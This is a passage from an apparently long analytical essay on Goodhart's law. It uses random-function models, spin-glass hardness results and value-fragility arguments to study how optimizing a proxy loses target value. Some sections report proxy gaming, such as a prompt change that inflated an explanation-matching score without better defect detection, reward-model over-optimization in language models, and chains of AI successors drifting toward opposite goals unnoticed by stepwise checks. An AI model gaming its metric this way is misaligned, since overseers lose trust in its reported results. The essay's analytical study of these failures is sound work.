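For a given level of accuracy, the results on random functions describe what a typical proxy retains, while the theorems of Cross and colleagues show that some proxy is disastrous. Both can be true of the same set of options. For example, in the original catalogue of 2^1000 designs, some draws of the normal errors would make the buyer choose a design of below-average quality, but the chance of this is less than 1 in 10^130 by Chatterjee's bound on how much the result varies between draws.

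Cross and colleagues say that their results don't show how likely a catastrophic proxy is. Estimating that would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. They suggest one that favors simpler functions, since there is evidence that machine-learning models do. But a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and almost any particular function can be given a high or low probability by choosing a suitable language. They expect most natural proxies to be well aligned under a strict test, and they describe their own spiked construction as not particularly natural.

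Other distributions could make failure typical. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) mentions a model from the same year in which an agent that optimizes over a large space of outcomes performs catastrophically with high probability. A claim about what is typical therefore needs to specify how the errors arise.

It is reasonable to expect a fraction of about ρ if the errors come from a process unrelated to the target, such as instrument noise. The errors' tails and roughness must also be known over the whole range of options the search will cover, including scores far higher than any in the test data. A high correlation on ordinary options is not enough, as the heavy-tailed catalogue and the larger railway junction show.

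The worst case is more relevant if someone is trying to fool the proxy, or if the search can change how the proxy responds instead of improving the target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports a test in which a prompt change raised a measure of how well a system's explanations matched the expected ones from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating their wording. The system became no more precise at identifying defects. The worst case is also the only safe assumption if only a proxy's overall accuracy is known and a bad choice would be unacceptable.

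More information about the top-scoring options can help decide between the two. In the junction with 1,024 states, checking 100 states at random would miss the wrongly valued crash about 90% of the time. Checking only the state with the highest proxy score would find it, as long as the person checking can recognize a crash before it happens.

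## What changes when the search is local or incomplete?

The results on location assumed a search that finds the proxy's highest point, but most real searches stop short of it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* notes that limited computing power always leaves a gap between the best model training could produce and the model it does produce, and that developers often accept this gap on purpose by stopping early. In the standard pair, stopping early doesn't affect the rule for value, but it can greatly affect location.

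### Value wherever the search stops

The derivation of the retained fraction used only one fact about the chosen option, that it depends on the proxy alone. Suppose a search looks only at the proxy, perhaps flips some coins of its own, and stops at an option x̂. The part of the target that is independent of the proxy still averages zero there, so

E[H(x̂)] = ρ E[P(x̂)].

If a search gets stuck, samples at random or runs out of time, the chosen option's share of the target's maximum is on average ρ times the share of the proxy's maximum that the search reached. For example, if the search reaches 80% of the proxy's maximum and ρ = 0.9, the chosen option has on average 72% of the target's maximum. The same search run directly on the target would have reached 80%, because the two functions are of the same kind. Using this proxy therefore loses a tenth of what the search could have achieved, however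 good or bad the search is.

A weak search, like a small catalogue, makes single draws less predictable. If the buyer scores only 1,000 designs from the original catalogue and picks the one with the highest score, the expected quality is about 3.1, give or take 0.5.

The starting point must not depend on the target either, except through the proxy. Suppose people have already found the target's best option, and a search climbs from there to the proxy's maximum. With ρ = 0.9, the proxy rises from about 90% of its maximum to 100%, while the target falls from 100% to about 90%. This is a simple example of the trouble Wentworth expected in systems that people have already optimized.

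### A search of a few steps

Power iteration is a standard way to find the top eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix and rescaling the result to a fixed length. In the quadratic model, we can run it on the target's matrix A and the proxy's matrix B from the same start x₀, chosen independently of both matrices, and compare the results.

After one step, the overlap between Ax₀ and Bx₀ is ρ in the large-N limit, because their coordinates are normal variables with correlation ρ. After four steps, it is

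(4 + 9ρ² + ρ⁴) / 14,

which is 0.85 for ρ = 0.9.

To check this formula, build a sequence of vectors from y₀ = x₀ and y₁ = Ay₀ by the rule

y_{j+1} = Ay_j − y_{j−1}.

Multiplying y_j by A gives a vector in a new direction plus an echo of y_{j−1}. The echo appears because A is symmetric, so the entries that turned y_{j−1} into y_j also turn part of y_j back. Subtracting it leaves only the new direction. For large N, the vectors y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on are therefore perpendicular and equally long. (Montanari describes a family of algorithms called approximate message passing, which make a correction of this kind at every step.)

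Each y_j is a polynomial in A applied to x₀. The polynomials are the Chebyshev polynomials of the second kind, rescaled:

S₀ = 1, S₁ = x, S₂ = x² − 1, S₃ = x³ − 2x, S₄ = x⁴ − 3x² + 1.

Applying the same rule with B instead of A gives vectors z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. Since the entries of A and B have correlation ρ, each step multiplies the overlap by ρ, so y_j and z_j have overlap ρ^j. If j and l differ, y_j and z_l are perpendicular.

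Rearranging the polynomials gives x⁴ = S₄ + 3S₂ + 2S₀. So four multiplications by A turn x₀ into y₄ + 3y₂ + 2y₀, and four by B turn it into z₄ + 3z₂ + 2z₀. If x₀ has length 1, both resulting vectors have squared length 1 + 9 + 4 = 14, and their inner product is ρ⁴ + 9ρ² + 4. Dividing the inner product by 14 gives the formula.

Plain power iteration is a poor way to maximize the function, however. The eigenvalues of A are spread symmetrically around zero, so repeated multiplication by A amplifies the components of x with the lowest eigenvalues as much as those with the highest, and the target's value stays near its average. Multiplying by A + 2I instead favors the highest eigenvalues. This is the same as gradient ascent on ½xᵀAx with a fixed step size, since the gradient is Ax and each step adds half of it to x and rescales.

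Expanding (x + 2)⁴ in the same polynomials gives an overlap after four steps of

(1764 + 2304ρ + 729ρ² + 64ρ³ + ρ⁴) / 4862,

or 0.92 for ρ = 0.9. After k steps on the proxy, the search has reached a share 2k/(2k + 3) of the proxy's maximum. We can use these expansions to calculate how value and location change with the number of steps when ρ = 0.9 and N is very large:

| Steps | Share of the proxy's maximum reached | Share of the target's maximum | Overlap between the results on target and proxy |
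|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 73% | 65% | 0.92 |
| 10 | 87% | 78% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 89% | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.13 |

For any fixed number of steps, the overlap stays above zero no matter how large N is, and it tends to zero only as the number of steps grows. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 adds about one percentage point of target value and removes most of the remaining overlap.

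The last column compares two incomplete searches, neither of which ends near a maximizer. With N = 1,000,000, a 100-step search on the target itself reaches 98.5% of the maximum, but its typical overlap with the target's best option is about 0.04.

Much of the overlap between the two results comes from their shared starting point. Even if the proxy is unrelated to the target (ρ = 0), the overlap is 0.36 after four steps. If the searches start from different points, the overlap in the table is multiplied by the overlap between those points, so two searches of the same target from perpendicular starts end at perpendicular options even when there is no proxy error.

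### Algorithms that respond smoothly to their input

Huang and Sellke (2021), in *Tight Lipschitz Hardness for Optimizing Mean Field Spin Glasses*, proved a general version of the formulas above. Take any algorithm whose output depends only on the function's random coefficients, and run it on two functions with correlation ρ. The expected overlap between its outputs is

w₀ + w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + …,

where none of the weights w_j is negative. If the outputs lie on the sphere, the weights add up to 1. Four steps of plain power iteration have w₀ = 4/14, w₂ = 9/14 and w₄ = 1/14.

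The proof writes each coordinate of the output as a sum of Hermite polynomials in the coefficients, which play the same role for the normal distribution as the Chebyshev polynomials did for the matrix. The terms of degree j have correlation ρ^j between the two functions, and w_j is their share of the output's squared length. The overlap therefore depends on how much of the output comes from high-degree terms. When ρ = 0.9, the correlation is 0.81 for terms of degree 2 but only about 0.005 for terms of degree 50. For the exact maximizer in the quadratic model, the weights move to higher degrees as N grows, so the overlap tends to zero for every ρ below 1.

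An algorithm responds smoothly if a small change in the coefficients causes only a small change in the output. One formal version is the Lipschitz condition, which requires the output to move by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the coefficients. Huang and Sellke showed that gradient descent satisfies this condition, with overwhelming probability, if the number of steps stays fixed as N grows. They showed the same for approximate message passing and for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient ascent with added random noise.

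Another version requires each coordinate of the output to be a low-degree polynomial in the coefficients. *Strong Low Degree Hardness for Stable Local Optima in Spin Glasses* (Huang and Sellke, 2025) uses a bound on how far such outputs can move when the coefficients change. For outputs on the sphere and polynomials of degree D, the bound implies an expected overlap of at least 1 − D(1 − ρ). With D = 10 and ρ = 0.99, the expected overlap is at least 0.9 in any number of dimensions.

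### Peaks that smooth algorithms can't reach

A smooth algorithm, meaning one that gives nearby outputs on similar functions, can't follow a maximizer that jumps. Suppose we change one random function into an unrelated one in many small stages and run the algorithm at each stage. Its output also moves in small stages, so its overlap with the first output falls gradually through all the intermediate values.

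For some random functions, a smooth algorithm cannot reach the highest values. These functions have an overlap gap, which means that any near-best option of the original function and any near-best option of an altered one are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance. A smooth algorithm that found near-best options at every stage of the alteration would have to cross that gap, which is impossible.

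In 2021, Huang and Sellke turned this argument into an exact threshold by replacing the single sequence of related functions with a branching tree. For a random polynomial on the sphere whose terms each multiply p coordinates, with p even and at least 4, the threshold is 2√((p − 1)/p) per coordinate when the value at a single option has standard deviation √N. Lipschitz algorithms can get as close to this threshold as desired, but their chance of exceeding it by any fixed margin is exponentially small in N.

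In the quadratic model, the threshold equals the maximum, which agrees with the table above. For degree four, the threshold is 1.73 and the maximum is about 1.79 by Chen and Sen's formula, so smooth algorithms reach at most 97% of the maximum. For degree ten, they reach at most 89%. A smooth search of a degree-four proxy with ρ = 0.9 therefore retains at most about 87% of the target's maximum, and most of the loss comes from the proxy.

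Montanari gives an intuition for the tree. The best-known algorithms can stop partway and continue along two different random paths, ending at two options of equal value with almost any chosen overlap. Repeating this produces a tree of equally good options. Above the threshold, the function has no sufficiently large trees of this kind.

Huang and Sellke's 2025 paper shows that smooth algorithms also miss stable local maxima. For the quadratic function on strings of +1 and −1, a local maximum is stable if changing any single entry lowers the value by at least a fixed amount. Exponentially many of these exist, but a Lipschitz algorithm has an exponentially small chance of finding one. It therefore almost always returns a string in which changing some entries lowers the value very little, if at all.

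Disorder chaos can also block stable algorithms directly. *Sampling from the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Gibbs measure via algorithmic stochastic localization* (2022) studies how to draw strings at random, with higher-valued strings more likely. When the preference for high values is strong enough, a small change in the function moves the distribution a long way, so no stable algorithm can sample from it correctly.

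These barriers apply only to the algorithms that the theorems cover. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) proved that finding the shortest path through a random network also has an overlap gap, although fast algorithms solve it exactly. Koehler (2025), in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem*, found that the gap depends on how one describes the options. Local search fails when it moves between individual paths but succeeds when it moves between shortest-path trees, which combine the routes from one point to all the others.

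### Random sampling and local search at the same score

Garrabrant's concern about human approval was specifically about local search. He thought approval could be a good guide to value among many sampled rocket designs, but a bad one after local search, which might raise approval without raising the true value much.

He suggested the following test:

1. Generate a target and a proxy for it.
2. Sample options at random.
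3. Sample more options at random, and improve each one by local search on the proxy, for example with a few gradient steps.
4. Keep only the options from both groups whose proxy scores fall in the same narrow, high band.
5. Compare their average target values.

The fourth step makes the comparison fair. Local search usually reaches much higher scores than sampling, so without this step the test could not separate the effect of the search method from the effect of search strength.

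Those who answered him disagreed about what to expect. One thought local search was more worrying mainly because it was more powerful, and would be about as worried by sampling if it had to go through a great many designs to find one that people approved of. Another expected local search to be safer in the rocket case, because a working rocket probably has many similar designs that almost work and lead up to it. A design that sends a persuasive message to the evaluator would stop working after small changes, so a local search is less likely to find it.

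In the standard pair, an option's expected target value depends only on its proxy score, however the search found it. Given the entire proxy, the target's value at any option x is normally distributed around ρP(x), with the same spread everywhere.

Two people ran the test with small neural networks and found a difference. Their target was a network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 10 neurons each. They trained it on 1,023 random data points because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could easily copy them. They then trained a proxy of the same design on the target's values at 50 random points. From each of 1,000,000 sampled points, they took 50 gradient steps on the proxy, then compared the starting and final points within narrow bands of proxy score. They averaged the results over 10 repeats.

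At equal proxy scores, points from local search fairly consistently had lower target values than points from random sampling. When the proxy was instead trained to match the target's gradients at the sampled points, local search did better than random sampling. A search that picks the best of 100 random points gave the same results as plain random sampling. We should expect this for any kind of error, because the search uses only the scores of independently sampled points.

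The failed assumption is that an option's score contains everything the proxy can reveal about the target at that option. This holds in the standard pair, where the proxy's slope and its values at neighbouring options add no information. In the networks, they evidently did add information, and gradient steps select options by their slopes.

A calculation with Gaussian functions shows how the sign can go either way. Suppose the target and an independent error have the same standard deviation but different typical slopes, s for the target and e for the error, and let P be their mixture with weights ρ and √(1 − ρ²). When a short gradient step raises the proxy by one unit, the target rises on average by

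ρs² / (ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²)e²).

If the target and the error have equal slopes, local search gains ρ units of target value for each unit of proxy score, the same as random sampling. If the target is linear and the error is quadratic on the sphere, the error's squared slope, e², is twice the target's, s². With ρ = 0.9, local search then gains 0.76 units of target value for each unit of proxy score, compared with 0.90 for random sampling. If the target is quadratic and the error is linear, local search gains 0.99. Maxwell made a similar point without the formula, saying that gradient descent mostly follows whichever of the target and the error has the larger gradient.

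This would explain the reversal in the experiment. Training on 50 values in 10 dimensions can leave the network with wrong slopes between them, while training on gradients reduces those errors. The experiment didn't measure the errors' slopes, though, so this explanation is untested. The experiment also covered only one small type of network.

The prediction of no difference also holds for a learned proxy if its score at each option is the target's true average, given the training data and a correct description of how targets arise. Every option with a score of s then has an expected target value of s, whether the search finds it by sampling, climbing or another method. The trained networks' scores were evidently not averages of this kind.

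### What happens to the target as the search goes on?

In the standard pair, the average target value rises whenever the average proxy score does, so stopping a search early never improves the average target value. In experiments with learned rewards, the target value has not always risen with the proxy score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied language models optimized against a reward model, a learned stand-in for a "gold standard" reward. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the result as a Goodhart curve, in which the gold score rises and then falls as optimization continues. The pattern was weaker for larger reward models and for those with more training data. If the average gold score falls while the reward model's score is still rising, the two scores can't be a standard pair. Karwowski and colleagues say the likely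 reason is that optimization changes which outputs the reward model has to score. This is close to Maxwell's warning about inputs unlike the training data.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. They drew a true reward and an unrelated one at random and mixed them in different proportions to make proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing strength and recorded the true reward at each step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below its peak, so stopping earlier would have given a better result.

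This percentage includes drops of any size, so it doesn't show how much value was lost. It is also consistent with the rule for averages, which allows the target to fall in some draws as long as it rises on average. Falls should be more common in small environments, where a single draw can differ a lot from the average.

Their explanation uses the linear case from the beginning, but with a region that has flat faces and corners in place of the sphere. Each point in the region represents how often a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, takes each action in each state. The policy's expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is less than 90 degrees, a search that starts inside the region and climbs the proxy raises the true reward at first. When the search reaches a face, it must turn and continue along it, and the new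 direction may lower the true reward. Each further turn brings the same risk, which is greater when the angle is wider.

Corners also change how the maximizer's location depends on the proxy's error. On a sphere, the linear proxy's maximizer turns gradually as the proxy becomes less accurate, but in a region with corners it usually stays at one corner until the error is large enough, then jumps to another. Karwowski and colleagues show this in an environment with two states and two actions. When the angle between the true and proxy rewards passes a threshold, the trained policy jumps to a different endpoint, and the true reward begins to fall late in training.

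They also derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids such drops in finite environments of this kind. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that for general-purpose AI systems, nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful. The two claims are compatible, because the stopping rule requires a mathematical description of the environment that nobody has for a general-purpose system.

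The 19.3% figure and the Goodhart curve for language models both measure value. To measure location too, someone could train two copies of the same starting model, one on the gold reward and one on the reward model, and compare their outputs and gold scores at each stage. A third copy, trained on the gold reward with a different random seed, would show how much of the difference in outputs arises without any error in the proxy. The quadratic model suggests this share could be large, since two searches that maximize the same target from unrelated starts end at unrelated options.

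## Is a fixed fraction of the value enough?

If the target includes everything we care about, an option that retains 90% of the value is 90% as good as the best one, and its distance from the best one doesn't matter. Any benefit of resembling the best option, such as being familiar or easy to understand, is already part of the target, so a penalty for distance would count it twice. A buyer with ρ = 0.9 may pass over half a million better designs, but this hardly matters, because even the best of them has only 11% more quality.

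This argument is sound if we accept the 90% figure, but that figure depends on where we set zero and how we scale value. The standard approach sets zero at the value expected from a random pick and treats every unit of the target as equally important, and neither choice is always appropriate.

### Starting from the present state

People usually compare a change with what they already have. Suppose the present state has a share s of the target's maximum. Switching to the proxy's maximizer then achieves, on average, a fraction

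(ρ − s) / (1 − s)

of the possible improvement. With ρ = 0.9, this is 80% if the present state is at 0.5, and nothing if it is at 0.9. If the present state is at 0.95, the fraction is −100%, which means that the switch loses as much as the best possible switch would gain.

The present state is more likely to be that good if the target is easy to improve. With 2^100 independent options, reaching 95% of the maximum takes a perfect measure and a random sample of about 2^90 options, which is too many for anyone to examine. In the quadratic model, a hundred gradient steps on the target itself reach 98.5% of the maximum. Maximizing a proxy is therefore most likely to make things worse where gradual improvement works well and people have already had time to do it.

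This is why Wentworth, in *Constructing Goodhart*, expected trouble in real systems. In his nail factory, the number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy, because extra machines affect the value only through the number. But the nails' size and strength also matter. Everyone agrees to changes that improve one of the three measures and harm none, so those changes happen quickly. Only trade-offs remain, and the sales and quality departments argue over them. The factory is then on the Pareto frontier, where pushing for more nails must harm size or strength. This may still help for a while if perfectionism had kept the number of nails too low, but enough pushing takes the factory past the best balance.

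The discussion under the post includes a version with two variables. The target is x + y, the proxy is x, and resources limit x² + y² to at most 2. The best point is x = y = 1, for a total of 2. Maximizing the proxy gives x = √2 and y = 0, for a total of 1.41. This is 71% of the maximum, which matches the correlation of 0.71 between x and x + y over the whole disc, as in the linear case. But 1.41 is the lowest total on the frontier. A factory that starts in the middle of the disc gains from maximizing x, while one that starts on the frontier ends up worse off, unless it started at one of the two ends.

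The loss can be much larger with more measures. If 100 measures share the same kind of limit, a random point on the frontier has about 80% of the maximum total, and maximizing a single measure reduces this to 10%. That measure is a very poor proxy, with a correlation of only 0.1 with the total. Even so, someone who started from a blind pick would count the result as an improvement.

A blind pick can also mean either random behavior or the pursuit of a random goal, a distinction Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and leaves the world as it was, while a superintelligent robot that competently pursues a random goal may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call the value of the best uninformed behavior "contemporary value", because they think of it as the value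 before anyone deploys an AI system. For software that manages an energy grid, this is the value of running the grid as people do now. They call the value of pursuing the best uninformed goal "primordial value", and expect it to be much lower.

In the standard pair, an uninformed goal is a proxy with ρ = 0, so primordial value corresponds to zero value retained, and contemporary value corresponds to the share s. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the two. If s = 0.95, maximizing the proxy with ρ = 0.9 would be catastrophic under a threshold of 0.92 but not under one of 0.5. We can't determine which threshold to use from value retained alone.

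### The same ranking, different percentages

Suppose welfare is an increasing function of the target, such as its exponential. The order of the options doesn't change, so the maximizers and their overlap stay the same, but the fraction of welfare retained can be almost anything.

In the quadratic model with N = 100, the target's maximum is about 100, and a proxy with ρ = 0.9 typically finds an option worth about 90. The table shows what this means for several kinds of welfare:

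| Welfare when the target's value is H | Share of the best welfare at H = 90 |
|---|---|
| H | 0.90 |
| 1 − e^(−H/10), which levels off | 0.9999 |
| 1 if H is at least 85, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| 1 if H is at least 95, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| e^H | 0.00005 |

The last figure is e^(−10) because an exponential turns a shortfall of 10 units into that factor. This is a typical share, but the part of the target that the proxy misses can easily raise or lower it by a factor of 20.

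For exponential welfare, a fixed correlation becomes less adequate as N grows. The proxy's maximizer typically retains about e^(−(1 − ρ)N) of the welfare, so keeping half requires 1 − ρ to be no more than about 0.7/N. Finding the right location only requires 1 − ρ to be well below N^(−1/3), which is a weaker condition. For example, with N = 1,000,000 and ρ = 0.9999, the proxy's maximizer is in almost the right location and has 99.99% of the target's maximum. But its target value is still 100 units short, so it retains only e^(−100) of the exponential welfare.

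The correlation also depends on the scale. If the target and the proxy are jointly normal with correlation 0.9 and N = 100, their exponentials have a correlation of only about 0.007. A reported correlation of 0.9 therefore needs to come with the scale on which it was measured.

We can identify the right scale from preferences between gambles, but not from preferences between guaranteed outcomes, which determine only the order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, there is a value function, called a utility function, whose expected value ranks all gambles in the order that person prefers. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses such a function to measure how good the future could be. We can choose any zero and unit for the function, but then each option's value is fixed.

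This gives the 90% a definite meaning. An option has a value retained of 0.9 if we are indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best option and a 10% chance of a blind pick. Someone whose welfare is e^H would give up the option at H = 90 for any chance of the best one greater than about 1 in 22,000. So H and e^H represent different preferences, and at most one of them can be a given person's utility. If H is that utility, and target and proxy form a standard pair on that scale, the fixed fraction can be read as the probability of the best option in such a gamble.

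Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future above 0.9 is "near-best", and one above 0.5 is "mostly-great". They acknowledge that it seems strange to rate a wonderful future below 0.5, because that makes it worse than a coin flip between the best future and extinction. They still conclude that most plausible moral views are this demanding.

Their clearest example is a view on which value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. On a view that limits how much value humanity can add, a far smaller society could be close to the best. They illustrate this by giving a hundred billion happy, free people a value of 0.0001 on a view without such a limit and 0.8 on two views with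 one.

Even a view that sets an upper limit on value can be demanding if it totals good and bad things separately. Once the total of good things is near its limit, adding more barely helps, while a star system's worth of bad things, spread over all the galaxies, could cancel more than half of the value. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit can be much more tolerant. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views implausible, because a tiny change in the balance could move a vast future from as bad as extinction to nearly ideal. Their conclusion therefore depends on which moral views they judge plausible, and someone with a more tolerant view could reasonably accept a fraction that they would reject.

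Some questions can be answered without a scale. If an outcome is certain, whether it is better than the present state depends only on the ranking, so the answer is the same for H and e^H. Cross and colleagues similarly let the user choose a level, η, and ask whether optimizing a proxy eventually keeps the expected target value at or below it. This test shows whether the result is acceptable, but when results are uncertain, the answer depends on the scale because the test uses an average.

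### Chains of proxies

The objective that a proxy replaces may itself be a proxy. Suppose that an AI system builds a successor, which builds another, and each optimizes a fresh proxy for its predecessor's objective with ρ = 0.95. The second objective is 0.95 times the first plus new independent noise, so its correlation with the original target is 0.95². After k steps the correlation is 0.95^k, and the original target and the latest objective still form a standard pair. After ten steps, the value retained is

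0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

It falls below half at the fourteenth step. To retain 90% after ten steps, each proxy would need a correlation of about 0.99 with the objective before it. If each successor instead gets a fresh proxy for the original target, the value retained stays at 0.95, however long the chain. (In high enough dimension, location is already lost at the first step in either case.)

The figure of 0.60 also assumes that each step's error is unrelated to the previous ones. Suppose that the errors all push the same way, so that the objective after k steps is

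P_k = cos(kθ) H + sin(kθ) H′,

where H′ is the same independent copy of the target throughout, and cos θ = 0.95, so θ is about 18 degrees. Each objective still has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before it, and each consecutive pair is still a standard pair. But the value retained after k steps is now cos(kθ), which is about zero after five steps and about −1 after ten. The tenth successor pursues almost the exact opposite of the original target, and a test that compares each system only with its predecessor would find nothing unusual at any step.

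*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which training on AI-generated data makes errors accumulate in directions unrelated to human values. If firms in the model also use AI systems to check other AI systems, the checkers' errors are correlated with the errors they should catch, so deployment can increase while alignment collapses.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) gives some evidence on a related problem, how errors accumulate when an AI agent works on a single long task. It treats independent errors at each step as a useful starting assumption that the evidence doesn't confirm. Failures cluster at a particular stage, and an agent's work tends to either go fine or derail badly. If chains of objectives behaved similarly, an average of 0.60 could mean that 60% of chains retain all the value and 40% retain none.

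### The fragility thesis

Human value may also have a shape that makes partial success nearly worthless. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system shapes it "with detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". (Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.)

He expects a galactic civilization of strange beings, with pleasures and goals we couldn't understand, if things go right, and a dull future if human values lose their influence. His thesis therefore judges the future by its value and doesn't require it to resemble anything we would have chosen.

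He gives three examples of a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks one part of it:

- Without boredom, it might replay a single, highly optimized experience forever.
- If it values feelings but not what they are about, it might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing so.
- If it doesn't value conscious experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't quite know whether this one is possible.

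Yudkowsky later summarized the thesis by comparing it to a phone number, where dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, though not that every omission would be. The essay states this conclusion without fully defending it, because he thought a full defense would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts.

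A product has this shape, but a sum doesn't. In the earlier example of a website with four qualities, maximizing a proxy that omitted two of them reduced the sum from 20 to 14.1. If we value the product of the four instead, maximizing the same proxy reduces it from 625 to zero.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of this kind. In a simple version with five independent factors (the number their figures imply), each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48. A product is also one way to arrive at exponential welfare, because if H is the sum of the factors' logarithms, the value is e^H.

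But a product can tolerate some kinds of error. Suppose that four goods share a fixed budget and the value is their product, so that equal shares are best. Maximizing a proxy that squares one of the goods before multiplying puts 40% of the budget into that good and 20% into each of the others, which still gives 82% of the best value. If the proxy instead leaves one good out, maximizing it puts nothing into that good, and the value is zero. The thesis therefore needs an assumption about the error as well as the shape of the value function. The proxy must omit or nearly omit an essential factor, and that factor must compete with the others for resources.

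### Replies to the thesis

*Formalizing the fragility of values* argues that small changes to a description of our values usually have small effects, although there are exceptions. Putting a minus sign in front of the whole description changes only one symbol, but it takes the description's correlation with our values from 1 to −1 and leads to the worst possible outcome. This doesn't refute the claim that a fixed fraction of the value is retained, because that claim covers only errors that reduce the correlation slightly. It does show that a nearly correct description doesn't guarantee a high correlation.

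A second reply, *On the fragility of values*, considers an agent that maximizes W + U, where U is human value and W is some other goal. It concludes that the resulting world will be good if one unit is a small amount of U. Suppose W can vary by at most one unit. The agent's choice must then come within one unit of the highest possible U, because otherwise switching to the choice that maximizes U would raise the sum. If W is instead an independent random function of the same kind as U, the agent's objective has a correlation of 0.71 with U, so the agent retains 71% of the value.

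The post concludes that human values are reasonably robust once they are fully spelled out, and that the fragile part is defining them. This is compatible with much of what Yudkowsky wrote, because his examples leave something out of U, while the post assumes that U is complete and adds a distraction.

A commenter on the post objected that an omitted feature may survive anyway. For example, nobody is trying to maximize carbon dioxide, yet the modern world produces a great deal of it. If happiness or knowledge were a by-product of what the proxy rewards, leaving it out would do little harm. This objection works only for features that help maximize the proxy, and Yudkowsky expects most optimizers to explore only as much as is useful and then repeat the best thing they find.

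In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith examines whether the thesis extends from Yudkowsky's examples to any slight error. He cites Katja Grace's point that the examples are all quite specific sorts of slight difference. The more general argument is that the correlation breaks down in the much larger space that extreme optimization searches, so the proxy's maximizer is no better than a random point. Carlsmith notes that this argument requires an account of when and why the correlation breaks down. The correlation never breaks down in the standard pair.

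Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that three main accounts of wellbeing (good experiences, getting what one wants, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship) support similar choices today, because money, education and health help with all three. An advanced civilization might design beings that are permanently blissful but have no knowledge or friends. Their lives could be excellent on the first account and nearly worthless on the third. People who compared the accounts using only present-day choices would find a high correlation and have no warning that the accounts could disagree this much.

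But the argument that any slight difference in values makes a future worthless under extreme optimization also applies between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine. If the argument holds, their ideal future is worthless to Yudkowsky. Nobody could trust even their later self, because a person's values may shift slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many people would produce a future far better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless goal. He suggests that if the argument fails between people, the reasons it fails might show how far it applies to different kinds of AI system.

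## Does distance from the ideal outcome matter in itself?

Resembling the best option has no separate value if the target includes everything that matters. But people rarely have such a target, and they often judge an option by how closely it resembles one they know is good. This is sensible only if the resemblance is evidence of something else, such as a high target value or an unwritten requirement.

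### Is an option near the best one also good?

For a linear target, an option's overlap with the best one equals its share of the maximum, so close options are always good. On rougher targets, closeness guarantees less. Suppose the target is a random polynomial on the sphere in which every term multiplies exactly p coordinates. Take an option y that has overlap q with the target's maximizer, and write it as

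y = q x_H + √(1 − q²) w,

where w is perpendicular to x_H and has the same length. When we expand H(y), the terms without w add up to q^p H(x_H). The terms that contain w once are proportional to the slope at x_H, which is zero because x_H is a maximizer. If the value and the zero slope at x_H are all we know about H, the remaining terms average zero, so

E[H(y)] = q^p H(x_H).

Gheissari and Jagannath (2016) give this result in *On the Spectral Gap of Spherical Spin Glass Dynamics* for any point with a known value and zero slope. The remaining terms form a Gaussian random function, which in 10,000 dimensions with p of at least 3 typically changes the value at a given y by less than 1% of the maximum.

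To keep 90% of the maximum, an option needs an overlap of 0.965 if p = 3, which puts it within about 15 degrees of the best option. If p = 30, it needs an overlap of 0.9965, which puts it within 5 degrees. An option with an overlap of 0.9 keeps 73% of the maximum if p = 3 but only 4% if p = 30.

These figures apply to options reached by moving away from x_H in a random direction. Another option with the same overlap can be far better. In the quadratic model, a random option with overlap 0.5 keeps 25% of the maximum, but a mixture of the top two eigenvectors with the same overlap keeps nearly all of it. Options selected for a high proxy score aren't random either. With ρ = 0.9, the proxy's maximizer in a high-dimensional quadratic model keeps 90% of the maximum despite having almost no overlap with x_H, whereas the formula for random options would give a value near zero.

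Good options can also be far apart on polynomials of higher degree. Subag (2016), in *The geometry of the Gibbs measure of pure spherical spin glasses*, shows that for p of at least 3, the most extreme peaks are either directly opposite each other or almost perpendicular. So all four combinations of location and value occur:

| | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|
| Near the best option | The proxy's maximizer in the linear case with ρ = 0.95 (overlap 0.95, value 95%) | A random option at overlap 0.9 when p = 30 (value 4%) |
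| Far from the best option | The second eigenvector in the quadratic model with N = 1,000 (overlap 0, value 99%) | A blind pick in the quadratic model (overlap about 0, value about 0%) |

### Checking an answer by its resemblance to a known one

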